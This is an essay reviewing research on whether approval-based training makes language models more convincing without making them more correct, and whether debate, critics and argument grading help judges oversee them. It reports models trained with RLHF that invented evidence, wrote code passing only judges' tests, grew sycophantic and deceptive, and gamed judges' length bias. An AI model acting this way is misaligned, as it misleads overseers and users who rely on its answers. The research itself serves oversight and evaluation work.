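In this model, selecting answers with even a weak judgement of quality improves them a little. Selection would do harm only if, among the highest-rated answers, higher ratings went with worse answers, for instance because a trick scores higher than good work. RLHF applies similar pressure more gradually.

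The errors that remain after training are mostly ones that judges miss, but this doesn't necessarily mean that judges accept more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which judges catch 60 and accept 40. If training corrects 30 of the 60, judges still accept the same 40, now out of 70 wrong answers. The false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 57%, but the number of accepted errors stays the same. If training instead makes 30 of the 60 convincing without correcting them, judges accept 70 of the 100 wrong answers.

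### Human judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

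The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each using a different reward model, which in RLHF is a separate model that predicts people's verdicts. One reward model was built on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, a pilot study had shown that judges usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

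The judges were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
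| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Rise in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first column, judges did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the harmless explanation does not fit. The judges didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

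The judges' comments and the answers suggest how training changed the model's arguments. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and it could start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with selective quotations, plausible statistics or subtle mistakes about cause and effect. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

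The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the judges thought of. Its programs were also harder to read, with more complex logic and fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely on those tests instead of reading through the code.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect. A method that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with flawed rewards.

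### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the code produced much of this effect. The code didn't give the reward model the passage, so the reward model could score only how plausible an argument sounded. It gave the model in training only the opening of the passage. GPT-4o estimated that this was too little to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

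Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That is reasonable to study, but the critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, where a model that can find the right answer has less need to give a convincing wrong one. The critique doesn't show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues reran only the general-reward version of the reading task and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Their objection to the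 programming result is weaker, since the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

The disputed version may even resemble philosophy more closely than a well-designed reading task does, because neither the model nor the scorer could tell which answer was right, yet the scorer still scored some arguments higher than others. But the scorer lacked a passage it could have read, whereas a judge of philosophy may have the whole argument and be unable to assess it.

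### Training against AI judges

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with AI judges, which makes it much cheaper. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

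Models that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. A panel of three such models, from different developers, accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model was allowed to reason, accuracy was about 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was under nine points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it has less room to grow when a more capable model makes fewer errors. This fits Chandna and colleagues' finding that a model given the full passage learned to answer correctly.

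Zhou also found an effective remedy by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. But this remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem and compare final answers. Two good essays on free will may reach opposite conclusions, so a judge that committed first would learn only whether it agreed with the author.

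Improving the judge's instructions may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases an AI judge favoured. It also reports that repeatedly rewriting a judge's prompt did not improve the judge.

Training doesn't always make errors subtler. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, rewarding them mainly for raising an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Against a sceptical juror, the models went from about one invented claim per case to more than six, and the later inventions were easier to recognise than the early ones. This kind of training rewards disguising errors only when disguise helps persuade the judge,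 and presumably this juror penalised inventions too little for disguise to be necessary.

### What earns approval besides being right?

#### A confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Some crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and others marked errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they actually contained fewer, partly because they were shorter.

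How assertive an answer seemed correlated with its rated quality (0.68). Good answers may deserve a confident tone, so the correlation alone does not show bias, but the missed errors do. Hosking and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than others of similar rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

A later comparison in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) supports the suspicion. Training on preferences made a model's answers more committed but barely changed the probability the model reported that its claims were true. Among deceptive answers, the share with strong commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one test and from 8% to 37% on another.

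#### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. In an idealised form of RLHF, the probability of each answer changes according to this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and raters' bias gives those answers one more point of reward than answers that correct it. Training raises the share that endorse the belief to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If only 0.1% of the answers had endorsed the belief before training, the share at β = 2 would still be under 1%. Raters' bias therefore matters most on questions where the model's answers were already mixed, which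 probably include many in philosophy.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement in the reward by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so someone has to know that the belief is false. Nobody can establish that a user's belief in free will is false. A developer could still check whether a model defends free will to users who believe in it and attacks it to those who don't.

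#### Empty and misleading language

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth to language models. It measures indifference by comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. If the two are unrelated, the model counts as indifferent to truth.

In one experiment, a model helped people shop for products with particular features. RLHF for immediate user satisfaction raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also changed what the model said about the cheapest product:

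| What the model knew about the desired feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's own probability estimates had not worsened to the same degree, so the change was mainly that its answers reflected those estimates less faithfully. The jump in cases where it had no information is the most relevant to philosophy, where a model often has no settled answer to report.

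Flowery language without substance and true but misleading statements also became more common. The misleading statements harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much after training as before. The flowery language had no measurable effect on their choices, which is reassuring for shopping but not for philosophy, where an essay without substance fails completely.

These increases were much smaller, around 8–10%, on a broader set of advice tasks. Liang and colleagues also relied on an AI judge to label the language, and people given the same task barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who wanted to penalise empty rhetoric in training would first need a reliable way to identify it.

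#### More claims, true or not

Selecting an AI's political arguments for persuasiveness can make them less accurate, even when falsehood isn't rewarded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved. In one method, which closely resembles the best-of-100 example, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. For open-source models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

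Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% when given other instructions. The instruction to use facts and evidence was also the most persuasive of the eight tested.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the total number of claims, true or false. Participants rarely had a way to check claims in a conversation averaging nine minutes, so a false claim was probably as persuasive as a true one. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate.

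*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a harsher trade-off. In three tasks where models competed for an audience's approval, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. Wei and colleagues found that honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. They got the best balance by combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for dishonest tactics. Teaching the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. The penalties depend on a list of forbidden tactics, and a shallow argument may use none of them.

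### Would philosophy be worse?

Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had an answer key. A developer who trained a model on readers' approval of its philosophy essays would see the ratings rise but have no answer key to check them against. Reading a sample of the essays would help only if the developer noticed faults the raters had missed.

The correlation between judged and true quality may also be lower in philosophy. If ρ were 0.16, like the correlation between early and late scores for the human ideas in the small Stanford study, the essay judged best out of 100 would have an expected true quality of 0.4.

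Philosophers need not work under the conditions imposed on the judges in these experiments. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a typical passage at an ordinary speed. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so people could find the right answers when they had time. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that careful readers would have been fooled. A philosophical argument also usually contains everything a reader needs to assess it, so a model gains less from inventing quotations or statistics.

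Expertise should help too. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with good incentives, and a philosopher looking for an invalid step is unlikely to miss it because the tone is confident. But time and expertise help less with choosing premises, since philosophers have had centuries to consider many of them and still disagree. Extra reflection also did not make philosophers' verdicts on the moral puzzles more consistent.

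Averaging several experts' scores would help only partly, because it doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose three things contribute equally to the variation in an expert's scores: the essay's quality, the shared bias and the expert's individual opinion. One expert's scores then have a correlation of 0.58 with true quality. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of experts raises this only to 0.71, and training will still reward whatever the shared bias favours.

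Careful expert judgement also takes a lot of time at the scale of training. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task was trained on 38,716 comparisons. At an hour each, one philosopher would need about 19 years of full-time work to make that many. A developer would more likely collect far fewer and train a reward model to imitate the philosophers' judgements. The AI writing the essays would then be trained to score well with the reward model, which may not match what the philosophers would have said.

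Most of the training experiments used small models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current systems. More capable models make fewer errors on checkable tasks, which leaves fewer for training to disguise. Nobody knows whether they also make fewer errors in philosophy, because nobody can count the errors there. Researchers could count errors of logic, though. They could train a model on philosophers' approval and ask logicians to look for invalid steps in essays it wrote before and after training. If the philosophers accepted a larger share of the invalid arguments after training, that would be direct evidence of the effect in philosophy, at least for this kind of error.

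## Do debate and critique help a judge who cannot check the answer?

When people rate answers for RLHF, nobody shows them the mistakes they have missed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having an opposing model point out those mistakes. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, each trying to expose the other's errors. A judge who may know far less than either model decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner is rewarded, so a model trained on many debates should learn not to make claims that its opponent can refute. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

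Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point instead of comparing every destination.

In theory, debate can help a judge settle questions the judge could not answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick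 calculations can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

With human judges and ordinary language, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as a question for experiments. In their experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed and revealed a total of six pixels to a weak judge. The judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw six random pixels. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and few arguments in words have a similar safeguard.

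### A single adviser for comparison

Most experimenters test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser is therefore wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which no one contradicts a persuasive expert.

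Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which ordinary assistants do not do. More informative baselines are a judge who reads no arguments and a judge who reads a case for each answer from advisers who never respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the second, called double consultancy. On harder questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single consultant. More than half of debate's lead over the single consultant therefore seems to have come from the judge hearing both sides. On easier questions, the judge was about equally accurate with debate and double consultancy.

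### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Careful readers agree on the answers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. For some questions, the workers also saw short passages that writers had chosen to support each of two answers. For others, they saw the passages and a written argument for each answer. About half of the questions had wrong answers that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the passages helped a little and the arguments added nothing, with workers right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the passages, and 72% with the passages and arguments.

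*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody rebutted them. It added counter-arguments and allowed judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference could easily have been chance.

Michael and colleagues went further and hid the story from the judges altogether. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, could read it and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges questioned both sides and decided when to stop. They were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In a debate, they read only about 3.5% of the story on average.

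When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this advantage vanished. GPT-4 quoted little evidence and often repeated itself, but it was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only about 60% of the time when a human consultant did. Consultancy may therefore become more dangerous as models get better at arguing. In a later experiment among models, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger consultants won more agreement and left judges less accurate.

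Persuasive skill had the opposite effect when both sides had it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected model debaters for their ability to convince a judge. The judges again could not see the stories, and the debaters' quotations were checked. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters' help, and the accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48% to 76%.

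*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone on questions about a passage that only the debaters could see, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

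### Claims on which judges already have a view

Most people already have opinions about free will, but not about the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy. When a consultant argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one, about half of them abandoned it.

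The advantage over consultancy was large among judges with mainstream views, but under five points and not statistically significant among sceptics. The judges spent about 11 minutes on each session, and no group spent that time reading the sources without an adviser, so the rise from 63% to 70% may partly reflect extra time and information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The claims concerned unfamiliar technologies, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference. However, judges who merely guessed again after the debate would score about 50%, so half of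 the improvement could have happened without anyone learning anything.

Debate sometimes made AI judges less accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The drop matters for plans to automate oversight, in which a weaker model would do most of the judging.

| Questions and debaters | Human judges without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
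|---|---|---|---|
| Stories judges could skim, human writers (2022) | 75% | – | 72% |
| Hidden stories, human debaters (2023) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 (2023) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden stories, persuasive models (2024) | 60% | – | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o (2025) | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty. "About 50%" reflects judges' stated confidence before they heard anything. A dash marks a comparison left out here.

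A debater's style can also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. Among 369 judges, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding probably has a smaller effect.

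They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Within each story the same side always opened, so this difference may not be an effect of order. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

### Something for the judge to check

Debate did best where the judge lacked a fact that the debaters could prove. A judge who has not read a story starts from a guess, and a genuine quotation is a better reason to revise that guess than a confident assertion. If one debater quotes misleadingly, an opponent who has read the same story can supply the next sentence. In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved key evidence that they had failed to get from a dishonest consultant.

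The early crowdworkers could already skim the story and read the quotations, so the arguments could add less. In the detective debates, judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although better judges may simply have been more likely to look for such evidence.

When debaters have no facts that are hidden from the judge, they need to be more skilled than the judge to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters usually have no hidden facts about a philosophy essay, because the judge can read the whole text, so they can help only by noticing something in it that the judge has missed.

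### When neither side can find the flaw

A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides its possible factors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. At least one of Alice's million claims must be false, but neither of them can find out which. If Bob has to name a false claim, he will almost certainly name a true one and lose the debate.

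In this example Bob could show the judge his test instead, but experts often have good grounds for suspicion without proof. The judge can't side with a critic just for saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, correct argument by saying the same thing.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can settle.

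Bob, as the estimator, could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all million claims are true is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so her argument no longer establishes that the number is prime.

The same move would work against an honest Alice. If the number were prime, Bob could still lower each probability by a millionth, and she could not prove an error that small. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. It also assumes that the judge gets the smallest claims right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under such assumptions an honest debater needs roughly as much computing power as a dishonest one. Their theorem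 does not show that people or current models can play the game well.

### Critics that look for mistakes

In a simpler arrangement than debate, a critic points out flaws in a single answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reports that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read criticisms from models trained to write them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes similar critics for computer code. These caught more errors than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with a critic reported fewer invented errors than the critic did alone.

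A critic that finds more flaws does not necessarily help a judge tell sound work from bad. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of sound essays and 50% of bad ones, and a critic then raises plausible objections to every essay. If the judge now accepts 48% of sound essays and 30% of bad ones, the false acceptance rate has fallen by 20 points, but an accepted essay is just as likely to be bad as before.

Training can teach a critic to exploit a judge's bias towards long answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions before a weaker AI judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also stopped the critic from explaining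 subtle points.

With the limit in place, the model trained with a critic reached 74.7% accuracy and stayed near that level. The model trained without one learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability is valuable where there is no answer key, because a developer could not tell from the judge's scores when to stop training. The developer would also need some way to discover that a critic was winning by length alone, which the answer key made easy here.

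### Solutions that a weaker reader can follow

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly made its solutions harder for people to assess. They then trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a separate "sneaky" role, for wrong ones that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier to correct its mistakes and repeated the process.

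People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier as a checker. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. Training the model to write clearer solutions also improved its accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone would have.

The method needs an answer key to determine whether the larger model earns its reward for helping or for deceiving. If a developer training a model to write philosophy essays had no key and rewarded whatever a weaker reader found easy to accept, this would be ordinary training on approval, which risks making wrong answers more persuasive.

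### Would any of this work in philosophy?

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers. Even the COVID-19 claims, though controversial among the public, were not controversial among the experts who labelled them. Debates on questions without known answers can show only who persuades whom. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older open model, Llama 3.1, won 51% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters. It generally scored higher for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, but there was no way to tell whether this brought them closer to the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which tested debate on subjective questions, found that the AI judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced its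 verdicts.

A debate also has to end at a step the judge can settle. The argument about primes ends at one number, but an argument about whether consequences alone make an action right may end at whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Even philosophers answer that question differently depending on the order in which the questions are asked. If the estimator gives the premise a 60% chance of being true and the prover insists on 80%, neither can point to a smaller, easier question that would settle the disagreement.

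*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees for a human checker in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A logician could estimate both rates for checks for invalid inferences, but measuring either rate for checks of disputed premises would require knowing which premises are false.

Following a single line of argument is also a problem, because many philosophical positions rest on several considerations, none of them decisive, and a debater might win by refuting only the weakest. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it, but they are unsure this would work when the parts do not combine in a simple way.

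Two debaters may also overlook the same problem, especially if they are copies of one model. If both take a premise for granted, neither will raise it for the judge to consider. None of the models that checked Stephen Hsu's physics paper objected that its central idea answered the wrong question, though they might have looked harder if they had been rewarded for finding mistakes.

Even so, the same affair shows how a good opponent can help. Once Jonathan Oppenheim had pointed out the problem, other physicists could see it too. Edmund Gettier's short counterexamples similarly let philosophers see a problem in the theory of knowledge. In both cases the objection was much easier to assess than to find, and a reader working alone might never have found it. A judge could therefore do better with an opponent's help than by reading alone, even if most philosophical questions remained open.

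Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wants judges to leave a question open unless one side has given them fully satisfactory reasons, even if that side argued much better than the other. That rule suits philosophy, though judges would seldom reach a verdict in debates about free will. The rule protects against weak arguments more than against shared blind spots, which Bowman names as a possible flaw in the whole approach. After months of practice, the judges in the hidden-story experiment still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

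Researchers could test the defence by mixing sound philosophy essays with ones that contain a planted invalid inference, and giving philosophers equal time to judge them alone, with a consultant, with a critic or after a debate. If the philosophers accepted fewer of the flawed essays after a debate than when judging alone, without rejecting more of the sound ones, debate would have helped them detect bad logic.

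## Can arguments be graded when conclusions cannot?

A debate or a critic can supply objections, but someone still has to decide which ones are good. Cooper and colleagues think people can do this fairly reliably even when they disagree about the conclusion. They claim that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, particularly when a judge sees an argument in context and rates its qualities separately.

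Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that it gives the wrong answer about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, or that it breaks down if the universe contains infinite well-being. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The trolley objection is more central to her theory but relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute but less important. The infinity objection would hardly matter if Alice had limited her theory to finite cases. Utilitarians and their opponents could agree on these assessments.

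Cooper and colleagues also claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. In support, they point out that people construct and consider arguments when they want to answer philosophical questions, but this shows only that people expect arguments to help. Grading arguments well may help a reader see which considerations deserve attention and still leave open what to believe.

### How to score a critique

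To test the thesis, Cooper and colleagues built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. Each entry contains a short text defending a position, a critique of that text and at least one expert's rating of the critique. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and language models, and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

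| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument? |
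| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the proportion by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. For example, someone might argue that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes X lowers the chance of Z to 50%, a reduction of one-third. Its strength is 1 and its centrality is 1/3, so the product is 1/3. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors.

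Several of the rules penalise critiques that only sound good. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critique names some of them. Raters give a critique no credit for strength for saying that most philosophers disagree with the position, and little or none for merely calling a plausible claim unjustified.

That last rule limits how well the scores could be used to detect an empty essay. If an essay makes only vague or obvious claims, a critic can do little more than complain that it lacks support. Low scores for every critique of an essay could therefore mean that the essay is sound or that it says almost nothing.

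### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of facts can establish, without some moral assumption, what anybody ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to refute them:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look like statements of fact. The first is about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and the second is about how accurate her beliefs are.

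One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only a report of a belief, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 must mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The critique describes this as a moral claim. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques open with the same sentence and conclude that the argument fails, so a judge who looked only at their conclusions would have scored them the same.

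Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9. It identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content because the belief is about morality. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. It was also one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, so it does not show how accurate the model usually was. Including rated examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these failures.

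### What the raters disagreed about

To measure how much a score depends on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques. Two others rated 43 and 23 of them. The raters worked independently, then spent seven or eight hours over two meetings discussing their ratings, and revised them. They were told to change a rating because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

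The table shows how far ratings were from the raters' average after discussion. The measure is a weighted average of the differences on each score, with half the weight on the overall score. A value of 0 would mean identical ratings.

| | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
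| GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025 | 0.169 |

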